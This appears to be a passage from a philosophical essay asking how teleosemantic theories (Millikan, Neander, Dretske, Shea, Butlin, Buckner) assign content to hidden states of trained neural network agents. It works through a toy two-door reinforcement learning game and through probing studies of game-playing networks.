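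The record doesn't completely rule out the lamp, though, because "the apple is on the left and the lamp is over it" also held in every rewarded episode with *h* at "left" and in none of the failures. The Encyclopedia raises the same worry about perception: food is no use to an animal that can't detect it, so the light that reaches its eyes may belong among the Normal conditions too. Millikan's best reply is probably that the tally has to be explained. Once the picker has gone left, the apple's being there is enough to explain the reward, and the lamp explains only how *h* came to match the apple. This agrees with the experiment in which a researcher holds *h* at "left" and moves the lamp, but the agent never went through that experiment in training, so even a complete training log needs a causal explanation as well.

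Millikan's theory handles the jammed latch better than success semantics does, because it limits content to conditions that Normally vary with the representation. The latch was free in every rewarded episode, so its being free looks like a Normal condition, but it is just as likely to be free when *h* is "left" as when *h* is "right", so it is not part of the content. Conditions that involve the apple itself are harder to exclude. If 1% of apples were rotten and earned nothing, "a sound apple on the left" would fit the training record better than "an apple on the left", although nothing in the agent distinguishes sound apples from rotten ones. Critics raise the same objection about animals whose food is sometimes infected.

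### What the encoder responds to

Karen Neander, by contrast, tied a state's content to the mechanism that produces it. In a review, Martinez calls her *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) the first book-length defence of this "producer" version of teleosemantics. On Neander's account, a visual state represents red if selection favoured the visual system for going into that state when red things cause it to, even if the advantage came from something else that tended to occur with red.

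The two views give different contents to the same state in Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, which he told in 1992 as an objection to Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run to a red flag even in the middle of a pack of them. On Neander's theory, the state means red, because the kimu never had any mechanism that was sensitive to snorf.

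Millikan accepts what follows from her theory. She separates the properties an animal represents from those that trigger the representation, and asks how else a tortoise could think "chow this way", since nobody can see that something is nutritious. Pietroski would reply that the kimu's behaviour around the red flag shows what they want.

In the two-door agent, suppose the game's program lights a lamp at random and then hides the apple behind that door in 95% of episodes. The encoder responds to the lamp, and the apple has no influence on *h*, so on Neander's theory *h* = "left" means that the lamp is on the left. This representation is true even when the apple is on the right, and only a fault in the encoder could make it false. The encoder also responds to the pixels through which the lamp affects *h*, but on Neander's theory the content is still the lamp's side, because training favoured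 responding to the pixels as a means of responding to the lamp, and not the other way round.

The verdict changes if the program hides the apple first and then lights the lamp over its door in 95% of episodes. Every probability stays the same, including those in the table, but the apple is now a cause of the lamp's position and, through the lamp, of the value of *h*. The rule that made *h* represent the lamp rather than the pixels now seems to make it represent the apple rather than the lamp, so *h* comes to mean "apple left", as it does for Millikan. Two agents with identical weights and training logs would then differ in what their states mean because two lines of the game's code were in a different order. Researchers can check that order by reading the code, an option biologists don't have.

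Neander might object that her theory isn't meant for a state like *h*. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that the theory covers only low-level, non-conceptual cognition. A value that the agent keeps as it moves down a corridor, after the lamp has gone out of sight, is somewhat removed from perception.

### The wall's colour and the agent's history

The unit *g* stores the wall's colour without error, but it has no content on either Millikan's theory or Neander's. *g* matched the apple's side in 80% of the rewarded episodes and 80% of the others (last row of the table), so the reward didn't depend on it. On Millikan's theory, this means that no consumer ever did its job because of *g*, and without a consumer there is no Normal condition. On Neander's, the encoder does respond to the wall, but training can't have kept the encoder for this response,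 because it never affected the reward.

This assumes a particular history, in which *g* came from the random starting weights and the picker never used it. In a different history, the picker chose by *g* early in training, before *h* was reliable, and earned an average return of 0.80. Later *h* improved and the picker switched. The two histories could end in the same weights, but in the second *g* was useful for a while. Biology has similar cases, such as the forelimbs of penguins and emus, which descend from limbs that selection favoured for flight. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection fixes a function. On that rule, *g* has no content at the end of either history. If older selection also counted, *g* would still mean "apple left" in the second agent but nothing in the first.

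A probe on the finished network gives the same score for both agents, and flipping *g* has no effect in either. To tell them apart, researchers would need to save copies of the network throughout training and edit each one to see what the picker was using at that point. They could also rerun the training with one unit scrambled from the start. If the agent learns just as fast with *g* scrambled, then *g* contributed nothing, at least in that run.

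Many people find it hard to believe that two identical agents could differ in this way. Millikan herself considers an extreme case, in which molecules come together by accident to form an exact double of you. On her definition, the double's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, because it isn't a copy of anything. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, and points out that nothing so complex has ever existed without the right kind of history. She also says that her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, so invented cases can't refute it.

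Her point about what actually exists is weaker for networks, because networks that behave the same way often have different histories. A copied weights file inherits the functions of the original. But someone could train a second network to imitate the two-door agent, rewarding it for choosing the same door and never for finding the apple. Its *h* could then have a different content even though every probe and edit gave the same result. Such consequences have led some philosophers to develop versions of teleosemantics that don't depend on history. Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that all of these versions face a dilemma.

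### Relevant and irrelevant variables during training

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured what information the hidden states of recurrent networks carried at many points during training. Their results therefore come closer to the record that teleosemantics needs than a probe of a finished agent does. One of their games, the T-Maze, closely resembles the two-door game. At the start, the agent sees a sign that tells it whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and it has to remember this for 50 or 100 steps. It receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall.

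The networks learned to estimate, for each possible move, the total reward that would follow if the agent played as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then takes the move with the highest estimate. In its simplest form, the update after a move is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\eta',a') - Q(\eta,a)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta Q(\eta,a)$$

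Here Q is the network's estimate, η is everything the agent has seen and done so far, η′ is the same history one step later, r is the reward for the move a, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.98. The term in the large brackets is the difference between the network's original estimate and the revised estimate based on the reward and the next step.

The researchers compared the hidden states with the belief, their term for the probabilities that an ideal observer who knew the game's rules would give to each possible situation after the same history. They used a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between the two. Unlike a linear probe, such a network can pick up information in a complicated format, though it gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. They did this for five types of recurrent network, each trained four times.

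Information and return rose together. In the 50-step maze, the linear correlation between them was 0.82 and the rank correlation 0.64. Across all five versions of the games, the linear correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 and the rank correlations from 0.30 to 0.67. In the 50-step maze, no network with less than 5 bits reached the highest possible return, and the best networks had about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits.

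However, little of that information is about the treasure. The maze has 51 positions and two possible places for the treasure, which makes 102 situations, or 6.67 bits. The position accounts for 5.67 bits and the treasure for 1. An agent needs only the bit about the treasure to play perfectly, because it can see when it has reached the junction. A network whose state always encoded its position but nothing about the sign would have 5.67 bits, above the 5-bit threshold, and would find the treasure half the time.

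The networks probably tracked their position because of how they were trained. With a discount of 0.98 per step, the value of the best move rises from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction, so a network can't estimate it accurately without knowing how far along it is. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating these values generally takes more information than choosing the best move. On a teleosemantic account, the state for position may therefore have the function of helping to predict reward, while the state for the sign also helps the agent choose which way to turn.

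In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021), Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues argue that we should judge representations in reinforcement learning by how much reward they lead to, not by whether they are true. In the T-Maze the two standards can differ. An agent that lost count of its position could still find the treasure every time, because it would turn the right way at the junction. If the training updates kept this state because tracking position improved the network's estimates, the state would be false even though the agent lost no reward. Rusanen and colleagues set aside the learning process, but teleosemantics needs an account of it.

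Lambrechts and colleagues then gave the games one or four extra variables unrelated to the reward. Each drifted at random, and the agent got a noisy reading of it at every step. As training went on, the hidden states generally carried more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. The same happened in a second game, in which the agent climbs a mountain while sensing only a noisy measure of its altitude. But in the maze, one type of network, the bistable recurrent cell, didn't lose the irrelevant information even with just one extra variable, and with four it failed to reach a high return.

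With four extra variables, the hidden states of the gated recurrent unit still carried more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones at the end of training, because there is more to know about the four extra ones. A rule that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about would therefore give the wrong answer here, while the direction of change during training gives the right one.

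The fall in irrelevant information is roughly what one would expect if training keeps states because they help. But teleosemantics doesn't require useless states to disappear. The two-door agent keeps *g* permanently because storing the wall's colour doesn't hurt its performance. The irrelevant variables may have hurt performance, since the networks had only 32 hidden units in each of two layers and noisy readings could have disturbed the estimates. The fall is therefore better evidence that these states were harmful than that they lacked a function.

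The information also kept changing long after the agents had reached the best possible return. Any further gains in information about the maze can't have increased the return, but the estimates could still become more accurate. If a state's function is the effect that led training to keep it, the function here may be to reduce prediction error.

### Features that come along with what was kept

A feature that becomes more decodable as return rises looks like something that training kept for its usefulness. AlphaZero's probes showed chess concepts emerging in this way. But the rise can come from a different feature altogether. Suppose the two-door agent's encoder starts by setting *h* at random and gradually learns to copy the lamp, so that *h* matches the lamp with probability p. Lamp and wall agree in 77% of episodes, so the agent's average return and the accuracy of a probe that reads the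 wall's colour from *h* are

$$\text{return} = 0.05 + 0.90\,p$$
$$\text{accuracy for the wall} = 0.23 + 0.54\,p$$

As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the return rises from 0.50 to 0.95 and the probe's accuracy from 50% to 77%. Both rise linearly, so their correlation is exactly 1, higher than any that Lambrechts and colleagues found. Yet the encoder never stored the wall's colour in *h*, and the wall never affected the agent's choice.

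Jerry Fodor thought that this kind of case was fatal to teleosemantics. If two features always occur together, responding to one is as useful as responding to the other, so selection can't favour one response over the other. The standard reply is that selection *for* a property is a causal notion, so a trait is selected only for the properties that helped cause its survival. This is why hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping. Biologists can find it hard to tell which properties of a trait helped it survive, but researchers who train a network can change the game so that the wall no longer appears with the lamp, then train the agent again. If *h* develops as before, the wall played no part in its development.

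Researchers can also vary the reward. Lambrechts and colleagues varied the type of network and the number of irrelevant variables, but kept the reward rule of each game fixed. Das and colleagues gave their agents different extra training losses but the same reward. A more direct test of teleosemantics would train one architecture in one game under two rewards, so that the same feature matters in one run and not in the other. For example, the two-door agent could be rewarded for choosing the door that the wall's colour indicates. The picker would come to use *g*, and on both Millikan's and Neander's theories *g* would then be about the wall. If a probe found the wall's colour equally decodable under either reward, that would show that its decodability did not depend on what the agent was rewarded for.

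Experiments like these can separate a useful feature from one that merely accompanies it, but they can't choose between "lamp left" and "apple left", because neither is a by-product. Neander gives the example of a gene in antelopes that changed the shape of their haemoglobin. This let them take up more oxygen and so move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, the encoder tracks the lamp, which sends the picker to the lamp's door, where it usually gets the apple. Each step helped to earn the reward. A perfect record of training would show every step, so it wouldn't settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander over which one gives *h* its content.

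### Whether the account presupposes representation

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different objection to teleosemantics and several rival frameworks. Wu argues that, in explaining how a physical system first comes to have representations, each framework relies at some point on concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent things. One example is Dretske's learning period. According to Wu, an indicator can acquire its function during this period only if the system already has the right architecture to take it up.

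A state is a representation in Wu's demanding sense only if it is directed at some feature and later processing is sensitive to what the state is about, beyond its place in a statistical pattern. The state must also be able to be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system itself, not just to an observer. Wu classes neural network activations as "statistical encodings", which are useful but can fall short of this standard.

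The objection would apply to the two-door agent as follows. Reward can favour the picker's use of *h* only if the picker already uses *h*. If using *h* means treating it as information about the apple, then *h* had content before the training that was supposed to provide it.

A defender of teleosemantics would probably reply that "use" doesn't have to mean that. At the start of training, the picker's weights are random, and the value of *h* only makes the picker more likely to choose one door than the other. Sometimes this leads to the apple, and the update strengthens the connection. After many episodes, the picker responds to *h* as it does *because* earlier matches between *h* and the apple led to reward. Every step is causal and can be described without reference to content. The theory would be circular if functions depended on anything that already had content, and Millikan doesn't seem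 to require that a consumer be a cognitive system.

A drawback of this reply is that the first "left" that led to an apple meant nothing, although it had the same effect on the picker as a meaningful "left" at the end of training. There is also no particular episode at which "left" acquires its meaning. Defenders of historical functions can accept this, since there was no first heart with the function of pumping blood either.

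Wu's requirement that failure be internal to the system is harder to meet. When a misleading lamp sends the trained agent to the wrong door, nothing in the agent detects a mistake, and its weights don't change. During training, the update does detect mistakes, because it compares the reward with the network's prediction. But that comparison is part of the training procedure, which no longer runs when the agent is used. A defender can answer that a diseased heart doesn't detect its failure to pump either, yet that failure isn't just a matter of how an observer sees it. Wu could agree about hearts and still deny that this sort of standard is enough to make a state a representation.

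## Whether training reward gives an internal state its function

Fred Dretske once tied a state's content to the end of a learning period, but by *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he was asking why the state controls behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks Dretske's answer into three conditions: internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment; the system learns to produce a behaviour B when it is in an R-state; and it learns this partly *because* R-states correlate with E.

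Before a bird learns to eat red pellets, its visual system already goes into a certain state when one is in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, the pellet tastes good, and learning links the state to pecking. On Dretske's theory, the state now has the function of indicating red pellets, and so it represents them.

Dretske distinguished the *triggering* cause of a behaviour from its *structuring* cause (Buckner 2022, *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*). When the two-door agent goes left, the triggering cause is that *h* stores "left". The structuring cause is the training that connected *h* to the choice of door, which it did because *h* tended to match the apple's side. So that past match helps to explain what the agent does now, even in an episode where the lamp misleads it.

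Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that evolution or a designer could set up the same arrangement, so it is unclear why Dretske insisted on learning. Butlin's first answer is that without the learning requirement, too much would count. A thermostat has a state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have a state that goes with the season. Few people want to say that either acts on a thought. Butlin admits that this doesn't fully justify the requirement, but grants Dretske the point.

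Buckner raises a different problem, about how reliable an indicator has to be. If a state indicates only what it correlates with perfectly during learning, *h* indicates the lamp and never the apple, so a misleading lamp can't make it false. If a weaker correlation is enough, *h* indicates the lamp, the apple and the wall. The agent gets its reward in every episode where *h* matches the apple, in 99% of those where it matches the wall, and in 95% of those where it matches the lamp. By that measure the wall is more closely connected with reward than the lamp is, although the wall has no effect on *h*. Dretske can exclude the wall, because recruitment is a causal process and the wall played no part in it, but he has a harder time choosing between the lamp and the apple.

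### Functions from feedback

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from cases where something behaves in a certain way partly because the same behaviour had certain effects earlier. Natural selection fits this pattern, but so does a gas hose that keeps leaking because the fumes overcome whoever comes to mend it, and harming people isn't the leak's function. Shea therefore allows only three processes to give an outcome a function: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the survival of the organism that produces the behaviour. An outcome that one of these processes has kept in place is a *stabilised function*. If the system also produces that outcome robustly, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances, Shea calls the outcome a *task function*. A state then represents a feature of the world when its correlation with that feature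 explains, in the right way, how the system performs its task.

Learning can give behaviour a function without help from evolution. Shea's examples include a rat that learns to press a lever because the lever sends electrical stimulation to the reward centres of its brain. The habit doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce, but pressing the lever has a function because feedback stabilised it. People in a laboratory learn to press one key for one picture and another key for another in return for points, and the points explain why they press as they do. Why points have this effect on people is a separate question, and Shea notes that the learner doesn't have to represent the points. If this is right, a game agent's training reward can be an arbitrary number and still give functions to what the agent does.

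Shea's account gives a reason to favour the apple over the lamp. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but Shea says only getting the grape does so *directly*. In the two-door agent, going to the lit door helps to earn the reward only because the apple is usually there. Finding the apple is therefore the better candidate for the task, and the match between *h* and the apple explains how the agent performs it.

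The apple isn't the last step before the weights change, though. The game's program checks the door and writes a 1, and the update depends on that 1. If "directly" means "nearest to the update", the agent's task is to make the program write a 1, and *h* means something like "a 1 is available on the left". Shea's account of rats in a tank of water suggests how he would reply. The rat learns to reach a platform under the surface because not reaching it is unpleasant. Shea counts reaching the platform as the function and the unpleasantness as the feedback that explains it. For the agent, this makes the apple the outcome and the 1 the feedback, which seems the natural division. It is less clear what would justify that division in a game where the program computes both.

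### One network, adjusted many times

A historical function, as Millikan defines it, belongs to something that is a copy of earlier items. The previous section assumed that adjusted weights count as copies, but they fit the definition awkwardly. In a population of antelopes, rival variants exist together and some leave more offspring than others, whereas a network in training has one set of weights that each update overwrites, so no variants compete or reproduce.

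Goldstein and Levinstein defend the comparison between training and natural selection for language models, though they discuss a different difference between the two, which is that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the error. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both are processes of optimisation, which create "a clear sense of a goal" and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They say that weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to stay, just as traits that improve fitness are.

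Because gradient updates are directed, the order of events differs from that in natural selection. A mutation spreads because animals that carried it did well. Training calculates which small change to the weights would have done better and then makes it, so a weight can take a value that no earlier version of the network had. The new value can't yet be explained by its past effects, because it has had none. If functions come from past effects, the new value gets a function only after later updates have had a chance to reverse it and haven't.

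Those later updates do a kind of maintenance, which is easy to see in the two-door agent once it has learned. The reward update multiplies every change by G − b, the return minus the expected return. With b at 0.95, a rewarded episode contributes 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and an unrewarded one contributes 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. Over 100 episodes, these add up to

$$95 \times 0.05 - 5 \times 0.95 = 4.75 - 4.75 = 0$$

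The updates for and against following *h* cancel out, so the agent keeps following the lamp. If the connection from *h* to the door weakened, the agent would find fewer apples, and the updates would strengthen it again. Each misleading lamp also pushes against following *h* nineteen times as hard as each accurate one pushes for it, so the apple's location affects training even in the episodes the agent loses.

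The leaking hose also maintains itself, which raises the question of whether maintenance without reproduction is enough to give something a function. Butlin answers that learning from feedback resembles natural selection in the relevant respects, because both can build complicated adaptations step by step and both enable systems to bring about outcomes robustly. Learning is also, in every real case, a product of natural selection or design, so learning processes have functions of their own. Someone who thinks that functions need lineages can still reject this answer, but would then have to say that a habit learned by trial and error has no function of its own either. Millikan's theory avoids this conclusion only by deriving the habit's function from the evolved mechanism that learns. A trained network has no such evolved mechanism, and the nearest substitute is the researcher who chose the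 training method.

Some game agents raise the problem less than others. The capture-the-flag agents trained as a group of thirty, while a slower process adjusted the reward for each game event according to which agents won. This is much closer to selection among rivals than training a single network is.

### Rewards, labels and goals

Dretske's three conditions mention learning and don't mention reward. Butlin uses this against them. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from *supervised* training, in which a program shows the network a picture, compares its answer with the correct label, and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely. After some training, a pattern of activations goes with pictures of pandas. That pattern causes the output "panda", and it does so because it goes with pandas, since training tends to preserve weights that connect the two. So AlexNet meets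 all three conditions. On Dretske's theory it should then be an agent acting on what it thinks, yet it only sorts pictures. (Dretske himself drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 1993, when he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.)

Butlin responds by pointing to two differences between reward training and AlexNet's training. First, a label gives the correct output for the input just received, while a reward only scores what the system did. Second, AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas a move in a game changes the situation the player faces afterwards. A game player may therefore have to make a move that earns no reward to reach a position from which it can earn a lot.

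His example of how a system learns this is the version of Q-learning that played Atari games in 2015. The T-Maze networks in the previous section learned by the same kind of update, which moves the estimated value of an action towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Because of the second term, an action that earned nothing still gains value if it led to a state in which a good action was available.

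Suppose that the agent in the two-door game has to choose each of ten steps down the corridor, and could instead stop in the first room and pick up a crumb worth 0.1. All estimates start at 0, each update closes half of the gap between the old estimate and the revised one, and the discount factor is 0.99. The episodes counted here are only those in which the lamp is on the left and the agent goes left and finds the apple. In the first of these, the estimate for going through the left door rises from 0 to 0.5, and the estimates for the steps stay at 0. In the second, the estimate for the last step before the door rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25. Credit moves back one step per episode, so the first step out of the room gains nothing until the eleventh. That step is eventually worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.86, so the agent walks down the corridor instead of stopping for the crumb.

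Butlin calls behaviour of this kind *instrumental*, meaning that the system produces an output because that output contributes to doing well over the whole episode. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to select its outputs by a process that is sensitive to such contributions. He accepts Monte Carlo control as well as Q-learning, although Monte Carlo control records only how much reward followed each action and not which state came next. The reward update described at the start, which credits a move with the return that followed, works in much the same way. He also accepts systems that learn a model of the environment and search ahead in it. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that searching ahead with a model makes possible a form of agency that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

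He then turns this into a claim about norms. Features of a system have functions if training preserved them for their effects, which is true of both AlexNet and the Atari player. The system as a whole has a *goal* only if some of its outputs exist because of what they tend to contribute to reward over an episode. So reward affects whether the network has a goal, but not whether its internal states can have functions.

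A system can learn from reward and have a unit with a function without pursuing a goal in Butlin's sense. In a "bandit" problem, a system repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which gives the most reward, and its choices don't change the situation. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems aren't generally agents, although they learn from reward. The original two-door agent faces something close to a bandit problem if it walks down the corridor automatically and only picks a door, and it then has no goal. Letting it choose its ten steps is enough to give it a goal.

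He applies the same test to a network that learns by supervised training to reproduce the moves of a reward-trained agent. The moves are still useful for reaching later rewards, but their usefulness explains only why the original agent made them. The copy's training didn't depend on whether the moves were useful, so the copy isn't an agent. A reward-trained system with frozen weights is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right sort of process.

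One could resist this by looking only at what a system does now. Butlin objects that an account based on in-the-moment reasoning couldn't tell AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither reasons much before it answers. But the two do differ now, because the player's moves change what it sees next and AlexNet's labels don't. An account based on this difference would count the copy as an agent along with the original. Which account is better depends on whether "agent" should describe how a system interacts with its surroundings or explain how its behaviour came about, and Butlin explicitly chooses the second.

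### Whether the agent is after the reward

Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward need not have reward as its goal. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

When the two-door agent finds an apple, the reward of 1 goes to the training procedure, and no unit of the network receives it. If the program stopped rewarding apples after training, the frozen agent would go on looking for them exactly as before. For the same reason, reward doesn't supply the basic desire that Whyte's version of success semantics needs. Whyte looked for a state that the right outcome switches off while reinforcing the behaviour that led to it, and finding an apple doesn't switch off any state in this agent.

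None of this contradicts Shea or Butlin. Shea's account requires that reward explain a behaviour, but not that the learner represent the reward. Butlin says explicitly that his "goals" aren't what a person has in mind when acting. They are standards for judging an agent's behaviour, given how the behaviour arose. Turner's point does undermine the common inference from "training rewarded apples" to "the agent wants apples" or "the agent wants reward". Training history gives a standard of success, but it takes further evidence to show that anything in the network functions as a desire.

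### Functions from use

Some philosophers think that AI systems are more like hammers than hearts, in that their functions come from the people who make and use them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, takes this view. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's causal history.) A system has the *deployment function* of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions therefore has that function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word.

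The difficulty is explaining how the parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole. According to the abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks lack functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers don't know enough about the components to have intentions for them. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Modern analysis traces this to minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of such structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, and the minerals contributed to that by forming plates. In the same way, a unit has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, whether or not anyone knows the unit exists.

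On this account, *h* has the function of carrying information about the apple if people use the agent to find apples, and *h* misrepresents when it fails to carry that information. According to the abstract, functions from training also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, but this account has one advantage: researchers who look inside networks usually want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people use the networks for now.

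That claim is convincing when training rewards something other than what the agent is meant to do. Suppose a programmer wants an agent that finds apples, but the reward code mistakenly checks the lamp instead of the apple. The agent learns to follow the lamp and gets full reward in training even when the room behind the door is empty. The programmer would say the agent fails when the lamp is misleading, but on Shea's account it has done its task perfectly, because feedback stabilised going to the lit door. Anyone who wants to repair the agent will prefer the programmer's description.

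Someone who wants to know why *h* controls the door still needs the second. Shea separates this question from the question of how a system succeeds, which its internal parts and their correlations explain. A history of stabilisation explains why the system has parts suited to the job. The programmer's wish for apples explains why someone started the training run, but not why the run connected *h* to the door, since the faulty code never checked for apples.

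Content that comes from use also changes easily. If a lamp manufacturer buys the agent and uses it to check which of its lamps are lit, *h* stops being about the apple, though the network hasn't changed. If the programmer and the manufacturer both use it, *h* has two contents. And it isn't obvious what researchers use a network *for* when they train it in order to study it. Shea sets derived functions of this sort apart because a designer's intentions are themselves mental states with content, so they can't explain where content comes from. This matters less to someone interested only in AI systems, which always have human designers.

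### Functions from future learning

Buckner instead looks ahead to how learning would revise a state. The theory covers learning in which a system predicts its own inputs, compares them with what arrives, and revises its internal states when the prediction fails. The content of such a state is whatever property this learning would make it better at indicating in its present environment, if it were revised at all.

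When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at the zoo, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" Her state for cats also responded to tigers, and she had never been better at telling them apart. It is therefore hard to explain why she was mistaken if the state's content depends only on her past. Buckner says that the state already meant *cat* because more experience would predictably sharpen it in that direction. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets, whatever happens, doesn't have a state about flies at this level, though Buckner allows that it may have more basic content from natural selection or simple conditioning.

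Buckner answers two objections to the idea that a state's content is where learning will take it. The first is that the system would have to know the future to detect an error now. Buckner replies that it only has to check its present predictions. A system that takes a decoy for a duck, for example, expects quacking and feathers, notices their absence, and adjusts. The second objection is that every revision would be correct by definition. Buckner replies that a bad revision produces more prediction errors, which tend to undo it.

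Shea objects more generally that functions that depend on the future can't explain why a system does what it does now, because a cause has to come before its effect. This objection counts against theories on which a trait has a function because it *will* help survival. It has less force against Buckner, who relies on a learning disposition that the system already has and that shapes its states as they change. Still, that disposition explains how a state will develop and does little to explain why the state controls behaviour today.

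The theory excludes supervised learning because a programmer supplies the correct answers, and the theory is meant to explain what makes an answer correct. A reward given by a game's program seems suspect for the same reason, since somebody had to decide what would earn it. An agent that learns by predicting what it will see next needs neither supplied answers nor a reward. The nearest example among the game agents comes from Das and colleagues. Their agent trained on reward alone had almost no decodable information about the shapes of objects, while an agent trained on the same reward and on predicting future images had a great deal.

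Prediction would also make a difference in the two-door game if the agent kept learning and tried to predict whether it would see an apple on opening the door. Relying on the lamp alone leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the apple, while using both the lamp and the wall leaves 0.23. Training on reward wouldn't push the agent to use the wall, because the wall never changes which door is best, but training on prediction error would. The agent would probably revise *h* to draw on *g* as well. The revised state would match the lamp less closely and carry more information about the apple, which is good evidence that *h* was coming to be about the apple. An agent with frozen weights can't make such revisions, so under the theory none of its states has this kind of content. Every game agent in the probing studies had its weights fixed when the researchers read its activations.

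### What trained the Sokoban agent, AlphaZero and Othello-GPT

The networks in the editing and probing experiments learned from three different signals. The Sokoban agent learned from reward for the results of its own moves. Its pushes change the board it sees next, and a push that earns nothing now may be necessary for solving the level later, so the agent clearly meets Butlin's test for having a goal. The states for box directions also meet the first two of Dretske's conditions reasonably well, because they correlate with the routes that the boxes take and edits to them change the pushes. The experiments don't show that the states meet the third condition, that training recruited them *because* of what they correlate with. To show that, researchers would need to edit copies of the network from different stages of training. Bush and colleagues saved such copies, but used them to compare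 probe scores with the benefit of extra thinking time.

AlphaZero is a mixed case. Its network learns to predict the moves that a search procedure preferred and the final result of the game. The network's own training therefore looks supervised, since it is given a correct answer for each position. But the network also guides the search, which chooses the moves that lead to the next positions. Taken together, the network and the search are sensitive to the consequences of moves, so AlphaZero seems to pass Butlin's test. The search also looks ahead using the rules of chess, which resembles the kind of agency he associates with acting for reasons. However, the programmers supplied those rules, and he denies that planning with a ready-made model is enough without learning. AlphaZero does learn, but it learns how to judge positions, not the rules.

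Without its search, AlphaZero's network is partly a copy of that search. Some of its states may have the function of proposing moves that the search would favor, and others of forecasting who will win. A state that correlates with threats to the queen could have been useful for either. Probes read the network without the search, so researchers have examined the part of AlphaZero for which the case for having a goal is weakest. The network's states can still have content if Dretske's conditions are sufficient, since those conditions also apply to AlexNet, an image classifier.

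Othello-GPT had no reward and never played a game. It was trained to predict the next move in lists of random legal moves, and its predictions didn't affect which moves came next. Butlin says that language models trained this way aren't agents, because their outputs don't affect their later inputs, and by that standard Othello-GPT wouldn't be one either. Yet Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict the next word, so training for prediction also selects for keeping track of the world. Their argument extends to Othello-GPT, since a network that registers who owns each disc can use that to work out which moves are legal, and the edits showed that Othello-GPT does.

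Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a difficulty for systems that have only dealt with text. Matches between a network's internal states and structures in the world are easy to find. A match gives the states content only if the network exploits it and this explains the network's success at a task. A system that handles only text may seem to have no task that involves anything else. A match with the world could also be a by-product of a match with patterns in the text, which explain the system's success more directly.

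The difficulty is smaller for Othello than for, say, coconuts, because the list of moves fixes the whole board by rule, and a predicted move is legal only because of the position on the board. One can doubt whether there was any board, since a program generated the games as lists and perhaps no discs ever existed, even on a screen. The states would then be about the position that the moves determine, much as a chess player's thoughts in a game without a board are about a position. A sceptic could say that this is only a fact about lists, but it would be a complicated fact, and the shortest way to state it is to describe a board.

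Human feedback can connect a text-trained system to the world in another way. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that certain language models can have states about the world, particularly those tuned with reward from human raters. In their view, such models need the right causal and historical relations to the world, but not a body or access to images. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that these models borrow their connection to the world from the raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution shaped for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its force when the standard is whether people find a piece of language adequate. Game agents make it possible to separate the two issues, because a programmer can base the reward on what happens in the game, on what a teacher did, or on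 neither.

### Four agents with the same weights

Suppose that four networks have the same weights as the trained two-door agent. The first learned from a reward for finding the apple. The second learned from a reward for choosing the lit door. The third learned by supervised training to pick whichever door the first network had picked. The fourth arose by chance when a disk error wrote those weights to a file. It resembles Swampman, the perfect replica of a living adult that emerges by accident from a swamp in a philosophical thought experiment.

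No probe or edit can tell the four networks apart, and each would find the apple in 95% of episodes. Their histories differ in the misleading episodes, which made up 50 of 1,000 episodes late in training. The first network lost those 50. The second was rewarded in all 1,000, including the 50 where the room was empty. The third also had a perfect record, because its teacher always followed the lamp and so labeled an empty room as the right choice in those 50 episodes, while the fourth has no training record.

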